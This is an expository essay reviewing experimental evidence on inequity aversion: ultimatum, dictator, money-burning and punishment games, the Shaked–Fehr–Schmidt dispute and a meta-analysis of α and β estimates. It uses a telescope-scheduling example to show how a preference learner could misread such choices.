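Learning about α requires choosers who are already behind or who would fall behind by being generous. Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley for *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. They argued that earlier experiments had confounded several motives, since rejecting an ultimatum offer both narrows the payoff gap and punishes the proposer.

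One of their games gives a player the same kind of choice as an ultimatum-game responder, but without a proposer. The player picks either 800 for the other person and 200 for themselves, or zero for both. Anyone with an α above one third should choose zero for both, and roughly half of responders in ordinary ultimatum games reject such an offer. None of the 36 students in this game rejected the split. But rejections were rare throughout these sessions. Even when the other player had passed up an equal split, only 9 percent chose zero for both, so the lack of rejections in this game is weaker evidence against α than it seems.

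In two other games, the chooser could give up 100 so that the other person gained 400. In the first, 73 percent chose 600 each over 700 for themselves and 200 for the other person. In the second, 33 percent chose 500 for themselves and 700 for the other person over 600 for themselves and 300 for the other person. People were evidently less willing to help when doing so put the other person ahead of them.

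Charness and Rabin also describe an experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf that puts narrow bounds on α. Participants chose between 625 pesetas each and 600 for themselves with 1,200 for the other person. Of 108 people, 67 percent chose the second option, paying 25 pesetas to fall 600 behind. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts this choice only if α is below −0.042. In another choice, only 12 percent paid 25 pesetas to keep payoffs equal, taking 600 each rather than 625 for themselves and 1,200 for the other person. That choice requires an α above 0.043.

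These numbers would lead the telescope scheduler to a very different estimate of Tom's α than rejected offers would. If Ana's β is 0.331 and the system adds the two utilities, it leaves the telescope idle only if Tom's α is above 0.669. The peseta data suggest that at most 12 percent of people have an α that high, but almost half of the Kenyan farmers in the ultimatum games did.

Some people who keep others from getting more don't seem to want equality. When participants in Charness and Grosskopf's experiments would get 600 either way, about a third chose to give the other person 600 rather than 900. But about 11 percent chose to give the other person 400 rather than 600, because they wanted to be ahead. A learner that saw only choices in which the other person could get more than the chooser would give these competitive people a positive α, just like people who want equality.

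Charness and Rabin pooled 903 decisions from their own games and estimated that people put a weight of 0.42 on the other person's payoff when ahead and −0.014 when behind. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, β is 0.42 and α is 0.014, with α statistically indistinguishable from zero. Charness and Rabin used the same logistic model a preference learner would, and they caution that the fitted values depend on which games they chose to run. They also accept that an α of zero can't explain why people reject ultimatum offers, and they attribute those rejections to reciprocity.

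For the rest they propose that people care about the total and about whoever has least. They write this as a welfare function

$$W = \delta\,\min(x_1,\dots,x_n) + (1-\delta)\,(x_1+\dots+x_n)$$

and a person's utility is a weighted average of their own payoff and $W$. Economists call the concern for the lowest payoff a maximin preference. As long as δ is below 1, someone with this utility is pleased when a richer person gains, so unless reciprocity comes into play such a person never levels down.

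### Paying for equality among three

Engelmann and Strobel test the theories harder in treatments where inequity aversion conflicts with a larger total payoff, a larger payoff for the poorest person, or both. Each of the three treatments below had thirty student participants. Payoffs are in marks, with the chooser's in the middle.

| Chooser's position | Option A | Option B | Option C | Chose A, B, C |
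|---|---|---|---|---|
| In between | 16, **8**, 5 | 13, **8**, 3 | 10, **8**, 1 | 70%, 27%, 3% |
| Poorest | 14, **4**, 5 | 11, **4**, 6 | 8, **4**, 7 | 60%, 7%, 33% |
| Richest | 11, **12**, 2 | 8, **12**, 3 | 5, **12**, 4 | 27%, 20%, 53% |

In the first row, moving from A to C takes six marks from the richest person and four from the poorest, and nobody gains. The Fehr–Schmidt formula scores C above A whenever 3α is greater than 2β, because C narrows the gap between the chooser and the richest person. An allocator that maximized the formula with the average values of α and β would also choose C. One student in thirty chose C. In a variant where A paid the chooser 7 marks and C paid 9, 77 percent still chose A, giving up two marks to leave the others better off.

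When the chooser is the poorest, the choice depends only on the sign of α. Anyone who minds being behind at all should choose C, where the other two have 15 marks between them instead of 19. A third of the students chose it. When the chooser is the richest, only β matters, and A scores highest under the formula because the sum of the two gaps is smallest. Most students chose C, which gives the poorest person the most.

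Engelmann and Strobel then fitted all the motives together in one logistic model. The total payoff and the lowest payoff both had clear effects, and the Fehr–Schmidt terms added nothing significant. When they left out the lowest payoff, inequality aversion became highly significant. Preference learning could produce the same error if the model has a feature for inequality but none for the lowest payoff. The fitted weights would then indicate a dislike of inequality in people who mostly wanted to help the person with least.

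### The replies

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, objected that the Berlin participants were all students of economics and business. These students may have chosen their subject because they care about efficiency, and their teachers then tell them it is desirable. For the comment, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, they repeated the treatment in which the chooser is poorest, along with a similar one in which the chooser is in the middle.

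When the chooser was the poorest of the three, 58 percent of 109 economics and business students in Munich took option A, which has the largest total, and 28 percent took C, the most equal. Among 83 students of other subjects, 25 percent took A and 54 percent took C. The pattern was much the same in Zurich, where the non-economists included 62 bank employees without a college education. Across all the data, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than non-economists to choose the most equal option. Women were about ten points more likely than men to choose it, and left or right political leaning made no difference.

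This weakens any claim that most people would rather have a larger total than more equality. The result probably has more to do with who studies economics than with what they are taught, since the Berlin students were in the first weeks of their introductory courses. The objection applies less clearly to Charness and Rabin. Most of their Barcelona participants studied economics or business and their Berkeley group was more mixed, but the two groups chose similarly in the game where a student could give up 25 to raise the other person from 400 to 750. In Barcelona 48 percent made the sacrifice, compared with 50 percent in Berkeley.

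Fehr and colleagues also criticize the regressions. In a group of three, let $T$ be the total, $x$ the chooser's payoff, $d$ the average amount by which the chooser is behind the other two, and $l$ the average amount by which the chooser is ahead. These are always related by

$$d - l = \frac{T - 3x}{2}$$

so no regression can estimate a separate weight for each of the four. Engelmann and Strobel left out the chooser's own payoff, and the inequality terms came out insignificant. If one leaves out $l$ instead, the total becomes insignificant, and if one leaves out the total, $d$ becomes highly significant. The lowest payoff isn't part of this equation, so the objection doesn't dispose of that finding.

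The relation holds for any linear learner, however much data it has. Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.1 on the total and an α of 0.2 on being behind. Substituting for the total makes the weight on $d$ zero, so a learner without a separate term for the total would estimate no aversion to being behind. The fitted function still ranks every allocation correctly, so an allocator that maximized it would lose nothing. But a designer who wanted to keep the liking for larger totals and discard the dislike of being behind couldn't separate the two in the fitted function.

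Fehr and colleagues add that people may think differently when they see each other as opponents. When economics students played an ultimatum game first, the share choosing the largest total fell by 15 percentage points in the treatment with the poorest chooser and by 25 in the other. This is a problem for both sides, because it suggests that neither set of shares would carry over unchanged to a new setting.

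Bolton and Ockenfels replied in 2006 with a different experiment. According to *Social Preferences and Voting* (2008), groups of three voted between equal payoffs and an unequal allocation with a larger total, and the preference for equity outweighed that for efficiency. But the voters were dividing money among themselves, so each vote could reflect the voter's own place in the allocation as well as a view about fairness.

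### Choosing without a stake

The choices of students who picked C when they were the poorest are ambiguous in the same way. C brings the others closer both to the chooser and to each other. Someone who thinks that 8, 7 and 4 is a fairer division than 14, 5 and 4 would choose C without minding their own position. Fixing the chooser's payoff removes the temptation to be selfish, but the chooser is still one of the three people whose payoffs are being compared.

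A spectator who chooses a distribution among others and has no stake in it is neither ahead nor behind, so α and β don't apply. The choice can only reflect the spectator's view of how other people should fare. Charness and Rabin came close to this setup in two small games in Barcelona, where the chooser divided money between two others. To discourage comparisons, the experimenters didn't reveal the chooser's own fixed payoff until afterwards.

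In one game, 54 percent of 24 choosers preferred giving two recipients 750 and 375 to giving them 400 each. In the other, 18 percent of 22 preferred giving them 1,200 and nothing to giving them 400 each. About half accepted a small loss to one person for a large gain to the other, but few would leave someone with nothing. Charness and Rabin's welfare function, applied to the two recipients, favors the first unequal split if δ is below 0.93 and the second if δ is below 0.5. A learner could therefore estimate a social welfare function from such choices without knowing anyone's α.

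When the 375 was their own, 48 percent of Barcelona students chose 750 and 375, even though they gave up 25 and fell far behind. That is close to the 54 percent among people who lost nothing by choosing this division. The gap would probably be wider if being behind had bothered the students much. But with 24 people in one group and 48 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

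A better test would have the same person choose in both roles. Suppose Tom, asked about two astronomers at another observatory, would give the spare hours to the one who can use them, but objects to giving Ana the spare hours at his own. His objection then concerns his own position, and α can reasonably represent it. If he would also leave the other observatory's spare hours unused, he has a view about fair division, which should be included in the judgments used to learn the system's welfare function. A learner trained only on his objection to Ana's hours would fit the same α in both cases.

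Spectators can also have motives of their own. The people who wasted a gift card, for example, apparently did so because they didn't want to look partial. A system trained on such choices would learn to leave the telescope idle even if Tom didn't mind Ana having the hours.

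## Paying to reduce what others have

Tom may dislike Ana having extra telescope hours but be unwilling to give up some of his own to reduce hers. Economists have run many experiments on costly punishment, in which people see what someone else did or has and can then pay to lower that person's payoff. A responder who rejects a low ultimatum offer also pays to lower someone else's payoff, but the price depends on the offer. In the punishment experiments the experimenter sets the price, which should make it easier to work out how large α must be. In some of these experiments, the people who lose money have done nothing.

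### Random incomes

In *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), Dawes, Fowler and colleagues put 120 students at the University of California, Davis, in anonymous groups of four. A computer gave each student a random income, and everyone in the group saw all four incomes. For each unit they spent, students could then choose someone in the group and either take three units from that person or give them three. Over five rounds, with new groups each time, 68 percent of the students reduced somebody's income at least once, and 28 percent did so five times or more. 74 percent raised somebody's income at least once.

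Students with above-average incomes received 71 percent of the negative tokens. Students ten units or more above the rest of their group received 8.9 on average, compared with 1.6 for those ten units or more below. The lowest earner in each group spent nearly twice as much on negative tokens as the highest earner. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, because the tokens students received in one round had no significant effect on what they sent in the next.

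The students also answered questions about how they would feel on meeting someone who had received more than they had. Seventy-five percent said they would be at least somewhat annoyed if they had 23 units and the other person had 37, and 46 percent said so if they had 19 and the other person had 22. Those who reported annoyance or anger at the larger gap spent 26 percent more than the others on reducing above-average incomes, but also 70 percent more on raising below-average ones. At least some of them apparently wanted incomes in general to be more equal, and weren't just trying to catch up.

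### When a Fehr–Schmidt player pays

Suppose a player is behind one other person and can spend one unit to lower that person's payoff by $k$ units. The gap shrinks by only $k-1$, because the player's own payoff falls as well. Spending the unit therefore raises the player's utility if

$$\alpha(k-1) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k > 1+\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

At $k=3$, a player pays only if their α is above 0.5, so someone with Nunnari and Pozzi's average of 0.467 would decline. At $k=1$, both people lose the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change, so nobody pays, however large their α.

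In a larger group, paying also changes the payer's position relative to everyone else. Let $n$ be the size of the group. Leaving out the target, let $m$ be the number of people who have at least as much as the payer, and $l$ the number who have less. Each unit spent puts the payer one unit further behind each of the $m$ people and reduces the payer's lead over each of the $l$ people by one. The player pays if

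$$\alpha(k-1-m) + \beta l > n-1$$

For the lowest earner in a group of four, $m$ is 2 and $l$ is 0, so at $k=3$ the left side is zero, because this person would close the gap with the target by two units but fall one unit further behind each of the other two. The formula therefore predicts that the lowest earners in the Davis experiment would buy no negative tokens, as long as they expected to remain lowest. In fact, they bought more than the highest earners did.

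Dawes and colleagues point out that Fehr and Schmidt's model is better at explaining who was targeted than Bolton and Ockenfels's, in which a player doesn't care whose income falls. But Fehr and Schmidt's model has trouble explaining who paid. The students may have compared themselves only with the person they were targeting, in which case the two-person condition applies. A learner would have to assume either that comparison or one with the whole group. If a lowest earner buys a negative token, the two-person formula implies an α above 0.5, while under the group formula the purchase can only be an error.

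### Burning money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) created openly unfair inequality among participants at Warwick University. Participants placed bets for ten rounds in groups of four. Two of the four received more money to bet with, and then a further gift, because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the last stage, these two had about £11 each on average and the other two about £6. Everyone could then destroy, or "burn", the others' money at a price of 0.02 to 0.25 per unit burned, depending on the session.

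Of the participants, 62.5 percent burned other participants' money, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings. Most burners destroyed more of the richest person's money than of anyone else's. Those who had received no gift burned other people's gifts almost one for one, but burned much less of what others had won by betting. Favored participants showed the opposite tendency, perhaps because they expected the others to burn their money and wanted to retaliate. The Fehr–Schmidt formula treats gifts and betting winnings the same, so it cannot explain either pattern.

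The price should also have mattered a great deal. The table gives the α above which a Fehr–Schmidt player would burn.

| Price per unit burned | Units burned per unit spent | α needed with one other person | α needed by the poorest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.33 | 3.00 |

Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 0.25 to stop most of the burning. The average amount burned fell at that price, but the share of people who burned had no detectable relation to price. A learner would therefore infer from the cheapest sessions that most people have an α of at least 0.02, and from the most expensive ones that most have an α of at least 0.33, or even 3.

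Participants chose whether to burn at the same time, and the experimenters raised negative balances to zero, so burning cost nothing to people who expected to lose everything anyway. More than a quarter of burners ended up below zero, but so did a similar share of non-burners, which suggests that this wasn't the main reason people burned. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* reports a later experiment in which only one randomly chosen person's decisions were carried out, so nobody whose decision counted could lose money to the others. Almost half of the participants still burned, eliminating about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

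Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove inequality as a motive. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements in anonymous pairs that stayed together throughout. The number of advertisements varied at random from one to three, so both students had the same expected earnings. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings at no cost. Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions when their partner could see the destruction, and in 39.4 percent when an additional random loss concealed it.

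A student who had evaluated only one advertisement was probably behind, and one who had evaluated three couldn't be behind. Since destruction was free, even a small α should have made the first student destroy more than the second. The researchers found no significant difference. They think people take some pleasure in being nasty, though they allow that some students may have struck first because they expected their partner to. *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) reports that in a one-round version, where destruction cost the destroyer money, more people destroyed when the other person might lose the money anyway. People who submit their preferences anonymously to a scheduling system are in a somewhat similar position, and might ask it for things they wouldn't do to Ana openly.

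In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) pooled many experiments of these two kinds. People destroyed money in 23 percent of decisions in money-burning games, where incomes are usually unequal, and in 34 percent in games like Abbink and Sadrieh's, where they are equal. If people destroyed money mostly because they disliked being behind, one would expect the higher rate in the games with unequal incomes. With other features of the experiments held constant, being at an arbitrary disadvantage had no clear effect on how often people destroyed money. A fair procedure for generating incomes reduced the rate by about nine percentage points.

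The comparison isn't decisive, because the studies differ a lot and disadvantaged people may hold back if they don't expect the others to attack them. Still, a high rate of money burning is poor evidence of a high α.

### Free riders

In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, regardless of what they contributed. *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* (Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) uses a version with groups of four and a multiplier of 1.5, so each unit contributed returns 0.375 to every member. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each person does best by contributing nothing. A free rider is someone who leaves the contributing to others.

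Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), suggested that many people hate being the "sucker" and may therefore punish free riders even at a cost to themselves. Dawes and colleagues modeled their experiment on a later one by Fehr and Gächter, and drew the random incomes from its payoffs. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a person with a high payoff had usually contributed little, so punishment could be a response to either the high payoff or the low contribution.

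The Fehr–Schmidt formula makes punishment of free riders surprisingly hard to explain. Suppose three of the four members contribute equally, one contributes nothing, and each unit spent on punishment takes three from the free rider. If the other two contributors don't punish, the third is in the same position as the lowest earner in Davis and won't punish either. If the other two have already paid, the third is ahead of them and will match their payments if α + β is above 1.5, but the sum is about 0.8 at the average values. The model therefore predicts punishment only when several people have an unusually strong dislike of inequality and expect each other to punish.

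Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, tested whether people still punish when punishment can't narrow the gap. In groups of three, students in Zurich each chose whether to cooperate or defect, and a defector always earned 20 tokens more than a cooperator in the same group. The students could then punish each other. In one treatment, each token spent took 2.5 tokens from a defector, and 68.5 percent of cooperators punished defectors. In the other, each token spent took only one token. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts no punishment in this second treatment, because the punisher gets no closer to the target and can gain at most β for each person who has less, which never covers the cost. Yet 59.6 percent of cooperators punished defectors.

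The cooperators who punished also took around 8 tokens from a defector in both treatments, although this cost them roughly 2.5 times as much in the second. They seem to have had a suitable penalty in mind and paid whatever it cost. Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation is the most important motive.

Dawes and colleagues object that punishment can make a group more equal even at a price of one for one. Suppose two cooperators have 24 tokens each and a defector has 44. If one cooperator spends 8 tokens to take 8 from the defector, the defector is still 20 ahead of her but only 12 ahead of the other cooperator. Someone who dislikes gaps between other people could pay to narrow that second gap. α still can't explain the punishment, because it covers only gaps between oneself and others, but the Zurich result doesn't rule out every egalitarian motive.

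Later experiments give conflicting evidence on how much inequality motivates punishment. In *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2012) found that people who lost money to a cheat punished only when the loss left them with less than the cheat. In *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, Marczyk (2017) found that participants in an online game didn't reliably punish someone who had created inequality without imposing a cost on anyone. He thinks inequality is only a secondary influence.

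Raihani and McAuliffe's result can be reconciled with Falk and colleagues' if people get angry only when someone's conduct leaves them behind, and then want to hurt that person whether or not this closes the gap. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't represent this possibility, because it treats the gap as both the cause of the punishment and the thing the punishment is meant to fix. Marczyk's result is harder to reconcile with the Davis experiment, where incomes were random and most students paid to reduce someone's income even though nobody had imposed a cost on anyone.

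Other studies test whether the same people dislike inequality and punish free riders. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009) found that people who showed a stronger preference for equality in the random-income game were more willing to punish free riders. Andersson and colleagues instead measured inequality aversion with a separate task, in which 320 participants chose between divisions of money. In their preregistered analysis, this measure didn't predict who punished free riders. The random-income game may partly measure a general readiness to take money from people, which could explain the difference.

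Andersson and colleagues also taxed and redistributed the money in some groups before anyone could punish. If people punish to equalize incomes, they should punish less after redistribution, but the overall level of punishment didn't change significantly. An exploratory analysis did find an effect in groups whose members started with very unequal sums. Without redistribution, a free rider with 100 more units received about 3.1 more units of punishment. With redistribution, the increase was 0.7, which was not statistically significant. Large gaps may therefore affect which free riders people punish most, even if they don't explain why people punish at all.

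### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people pay to punish those who contributed, which economists call antisocial punishment. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found more of it in societies with lower national income and weaker rule of law, as *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* recounts. These are correlations, and antisocial punishment might itself weaken the rule of law.

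Inequality aversion can produce a little antisocial punishment. A contributor who pays to punish a free rider falls behind any contributors who didn't pay, and may then want to lower those contributors' payoffs. *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment* (Thöni, 2013) derived the conditions for this from Fehr and Schmidt's model and checked them against data from three studies. Most of the antisocial punishment in the data didn't meet these conditions.

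The defectors in Zurich, by contrast, seem to have paid to punish only when it would increase their lead over the other person. In the treatment with more effective punishment, 34 percent of them paid to punish cooperators, who were already 20 tokens behind, and 40 percent paid to punish other defectors. When punishment took only one token for each token spent, none of the 46 defectors punished a cooperator and only one punished another defector. Someone who pays to increase their lead has a negative β, which Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions exclude.

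### What an allocator would do with each motive

Suppose Ana has more telescope time than Tom, and Tom gives up one hour so that she loses three. A learner given only the hours will infer that his α is above 0.5. He may have wanted to reduce the gap, retaliate for something Ana did, enforce a norm, or see her have less.

If Tom dislikes the gap itself, α describes his preference correctly. But his α may still be below 0.669, and a system that adds up the two utilities leaves the telescope idle only if α is above that level. With an α of 0.669, Tom would give up one of his own hours to remove as few as 2.5 of hers.

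Spite could also explain this choice. Fehr and Schmidt describe a spiteful person as one who always values other people's payoffs negatively, regardless of the distribution or how the others have behaved. If Tom is spiteful, he will also accept a loss to take hours from Ana when they are level or he is ahead, so a learner needs choices from those positions to distinguish spite from inequity aversion. If the designer requires β to be at least zero, the learner can't represent spite and may record Tom's as a high α. Without that restriction, a system that maximized Tom's utility would keep taking hours from Ana after they were equal. With it, the system would stop at equality, but the model would represent Tom's wish to see Ana lose as a concern about fairness.

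If Tom was retaliating, his payment is evidence of how he treats people who have wronged him. Ana hasn't wronged him by being able to use the spare hours, so a system that applied the same α to those hours would treat her as if she had. More data of the same kind might not correct this. In the Zurich games, a defector was always 20 tokens ahead of a cooperator, so even a learner that recorded everyone's conduct couldn't tell from the choice of targets whether people were reacting to the defection or to the gap. It would need experiments that separate the two, with random incomes or with a price at which punishment can't narrow the gap.

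Norm enforcement justifies deterring an act, but it doesn't justify leaving people with less just because they are ahead. Suppose some astronomers book hours and don't use them, and their colleagues give up some of their own time to have those astronomers' hours cut. The observatory could reasonably respond with a rule that anyone who wastes a booking loses the next one. Everyone would know the rule in advance, and it would take nothing from people who used their time. A system that learned an α from the same sacrifices would instead penalize any astronomer's lead, including Ana's. But Ana can't move her star, so withholding the spare hours wouldn't deter anything.

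Deterrence can also remove the data a system would learn from. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which participants could choose between groups with and without punishment. Participants converged on the groups with punishment, where the threat eventually produced full cooperation and nobody had to punish anyone. A system trained only on the later rounds would have no examples of people paying to reduce another person's payoff, even though the participants' willingness to do so kept everyone cooperating.

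## What forty articles estimate

The experiments described so far imply values of α from slightly below zero to well above 1, so anyone who uses the Fehr–Schmidt formula has to choose its parameter values. Fehr and Schmidt first did so in 1999, when they assumed a population of four types.

| Share of people | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 |

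The average α in this population is 0.85 and the average β is 0.315. Fehr and Schmidt inferred α from rejected offers in ultimatum games. They judged that about 10 percent of responders insist on nearly half of the sum, 30 percent on a third and another 30 percent on a quarter, which correspond to α's of 4, 1 and 0.5. They inferred β from the offers themselves. About 40 percent of proposers suggested an equal split, which in the model implies a β of at least 0.5, and they assigned these proposers a β of 0.6.

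α rises steeply as the lowest acceptable share nears half, so the average α depends heavily on the most demanding 10 percent. Giving that group an α of 10 instead of 4 would raise the average from 0.85 to 1.45.

### The dispute over the 1999 numbers

In March 2005 the economist Avner Shaked emailed more than 300 game theorists a pamphlet about these numbers, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked 2005). He objected that many other distributions fit the ultimatum data equally well. The data don't show how the same person behaves as proposer and as responder, so they can't show whether people with a high α also have a high β. An equal offer also shows only that β is at least 0.5, not that it is 0.6.

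Shaked argued that setting the highest β at 0.6 mattered when Fehr and Schmidt applied their numbers to other games. In one of these games, a proposer makes an offer to five competing responders. About 80 percent of responders in the experiment accepted less than 2 percent of the sum. The model predicts this outcome with certainty if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer's β is below 5/6. If the highest β is 0.6, every proposer meets the second condition, and the model predicts the outcome in 83 percent of groups. If the highest β is 0.84, the figure falls to 50 percent. Shaked also complained that Fehr and Schmidt had called this test "rather crude" in 1999 but wrote of "quantitatively accurate predictions" in a later survey.

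Fehr and Schmidt (2005) replied that they had never claimed their distribution was the only one that fits. They had chosen a β of 0.6 because it implies that someone will give up a dollar if the other person gains at least 67 cents, which they found plausible. At a β of 0.84, a gain of 19 cents would be enough. They acknowledged that they had assumed the link between α and β for simplicity, and that 0.6 was barely high enough to explain cooperation in a public goods game with punishment.

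Shaked was right that the ultimatum data do not determine the highest β. The other games could narrow it to between 0.6 and 0.83, but they could then no longer be used to test the model. Fehr and Schmidt's defense works for the modest claim they made in 1999, that one plausible set of numbers roughly fits several games. It works less well if the numbers are treated as measurements. Nunnari and Pozzi note that economists have used these numbers as a benchmark for policy recommendations.

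Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequity aversion as a case study in how the field could tighten its standards. They complained, among other things, that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model" to suit new data. In three later papers on contracts, Fehr, Schmidt and their coauthors had assumed that 60 percent of people are selfish and the other 40 percent have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that solving these games with four types would have been very tedious, that they had used the same two types in all three papers, and that the papers weren't meant to test the theory.

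Fehr and Schmidt also defended the model as a predictor of averages. In one contract experiment it predicted an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, and the observed averages were 15.0 and 5.2. It was less accurate for the bonuses employers chose to pay, predicting 6.2 when the actual figure was 10.4. Many employers paid a bonus smaller than the amount that would equalize payoffs, and some paid a bonus at one time but not at another for the same effort. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) sided with Fehr and Schmidt and called the critique deeply flawed. Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder that neither reply had disputed any of their facts.

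### The same people in four games

Measuring α and β in the same people is a better way to find out how they are related. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) did this in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, estimating β from the dictator choices described earlier and α from an ultimatum game over £20. Among the 61 people who chose consistently, α averaged 1.18 and β averaged 0.47. The ultimatum game limited α to between 0 and 4.5, so the average α partly reflects those limits.

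Each person also played two other games without learning the results of earlier ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, one player chose first whether to cooperate or defect. If the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate, giving each £14, or defect, giving the second player £17 and the first £7. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, defecting is worth 17 − 10β to the second player, so anyone with a β above 0.3 should cooperate. In a two-player public goods game, each pound contributed paid each player 70 pence. Contributing a pound costs the giver 30 pence and narrows any lead by a pound, so people with a β above 0.3 should also be willing to match what they expect the other player to contribute.

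Blanco and colleagues found that the model predicted the behavior of the group as a whole quite well but often failed for individuals. A person's α and β from the first two games explained little of what that person did in the others. The researchers suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that a person with one strong motive may not have the others.

A model can predict a group's behavior perfectly and still predict individual choices little better than chance. Suppose a model predicts that people with a β above 0.3 will return the first player's cooperation. If 60 percent of people have a β that high and 60 percent return cooperation, the totals match. But if the two traits are unrelated, the model predicts the right choice for only 52 percent of people. That may be enough for an employer who wants to know how a contract will work on average, but a system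 that divides telescope time between Ana and Tom would need accurate predictions for each of them.

### Pooling 289 estimates

By 2022 there were enough estimates to combine. Nunnari and Pozzi searched three databases for work that cites Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 article, found 1,916 articles, and kept the 40 that estimated α or β with the model or an extension of it. These articles report 145 estimates of α and 144 of β from 42 studies. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, and about three quarters used college students. The participants lived in Europe, Turkey, the United States and China, so the pooled averages don't cover groups such as the Kenyan farmers who rejected many ultimatum offers.

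The raw average of the estimates is a poor summary, because some are much more precise than others and one paper alone supplies 21 values of α. Nunnari and Pozzi therefore fitted a model in which estimate $j$ from study $i$ is

$$\hat{\alpha}_{ij} = \alpha_0 + u_i + v_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how far study $i$ departs from it, $v_{ij}$ is how far one estimate departs from the rest of its study, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is sampling error. The model gives more weight to precise estimates and stops a paper with many estimates from dominating the average. A Bayesian version gives the averages used in earlier sections, 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. The true average has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.302 and 0.642 for α and between 0.266 and 0.396 for β.

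The average estimate of α has changed little as the data have grown. In *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (July 2022), an earlier version of the same work, Nunnari and Pozzi found an average of 0.426 across 85 estimates from 26 articles.

The individual estimates, however, vary widely. The raw median of α is only 0.12, and 57 of the 145 estimates, about 40 percent, are zero or negative. Of these, 36 are significantly below zero, so they aren't just noisy measurements of a small positive α. Sampling error explains almost none of the variation. About 58 percent of it lies between studies and 42 percent between estimates within the same study. In a simpler version of the model, which puts the average α at 0.30, the spread implies that 95 percent of true values lie between roughly −0.8 and 1.4. The interval around 0.467 is much narrower because it covers only uncertainty about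 the average, so a designer can't use it to predict α in a new group of people or a new task.

The estimates also contradict two of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. Of the 140 pairs of α and β estimates, 83 have an α no larger than β. The correlation between α and β is 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of these pairs are averages over many people, but several groups, including Blanco and colleagues, found no clear link within individuals either.

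In their meta-analysis, Nunnari and Pozzi overstate how much the average person who is behind would pay to take a dollar from the person ahead. They write 87 cents, but the formula allows at most about 32 cents. At that rate, Tom would give up one of his own hours for every 3.1 hours Ana lost.

### Games and individual decisions

α depends heavily on the task. Nunnari and Pozzi separate strategic games, in which a person's earnings also depend on what others do, from decisions one person makes alone, such as choosing from a list of payoffs. The weighted averages below come from their regression.

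| | Strategic games | Individual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| α, raw median | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| α, raw mean | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| α, weighted average | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| β, weighted average | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The weighted α from games is about three and a half times as large as the one from individual decisions. The difference of 0.59 is statistically significant and larger than the pooled average. Nunnari and Pozzi think α from games includes reciprocity, as the ultimatum experiments suggest. Part of the gap may also come from how α is measured, because an ultimatum game can't produce a negative α and a list of payoffs can.

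The difference is reversed for β. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people feel more uncomfortable about being ahead when they alone determine the result. If so, the two kinds of task differ in more than whether people can retaliate.

These comparisons are mostly between different studies with different participants, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, 0.467 combines two quite different numbers, and it would change if researchers ran more experiments of one kind. The choice of task could determine whether the telescope is left idle, since the scheduler in the earlier example starts to do that at an α of 0.669, which is below 0.83 but well above 0.24. In the individual decisions, the weighted average is still significantly above zero, which indicates a dislike of being behind, but more than half of those estimates of α are negative.

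### Estimates that may be missing

Researchers who expect people to dislike being behind may be less likely to publish a negative α, which would make the pooled average too high. Nunnari and Pozzi looked for signs of this by plotting each estimate against its standard error. Without selective reporting, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the average, but for α, large, imprecise negative values are missing.

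To correct for this, Nunnari and Pozzi estimated how α rises with the standard error and extrapolated to a standard error of zero. The average α falls to 0.340, with a 95 percent interval from 0.188 to 0.492, and the average β rises to about 0.40. Among studies that report enough information to calculate their standard errors, the corrected α is 0.192. After the correction, Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β no longer holds on average.

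The number of results also jumps slightly just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which can mean that researchers adjusted their analyses until they crossed it. But very small p-values are much more common than values just under 0.05, as one would expect if the effects are real. This pattern shows that α usually differs from zero, though it is weak evidence about the size or sign of the average because some of the significant estimates are negative.

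Nunnari and Pozzi find no compelling evidence of selective reporting. They point out that some tasks can't yield negative values of α, so such values would be missing even if everyone published everything. That is a fair explanation for the lopsided plot, but it doesn't make 0.467 more trustworthy. Excluding negative values makes the average too high, whether the tasks rule them out or journals reject them.

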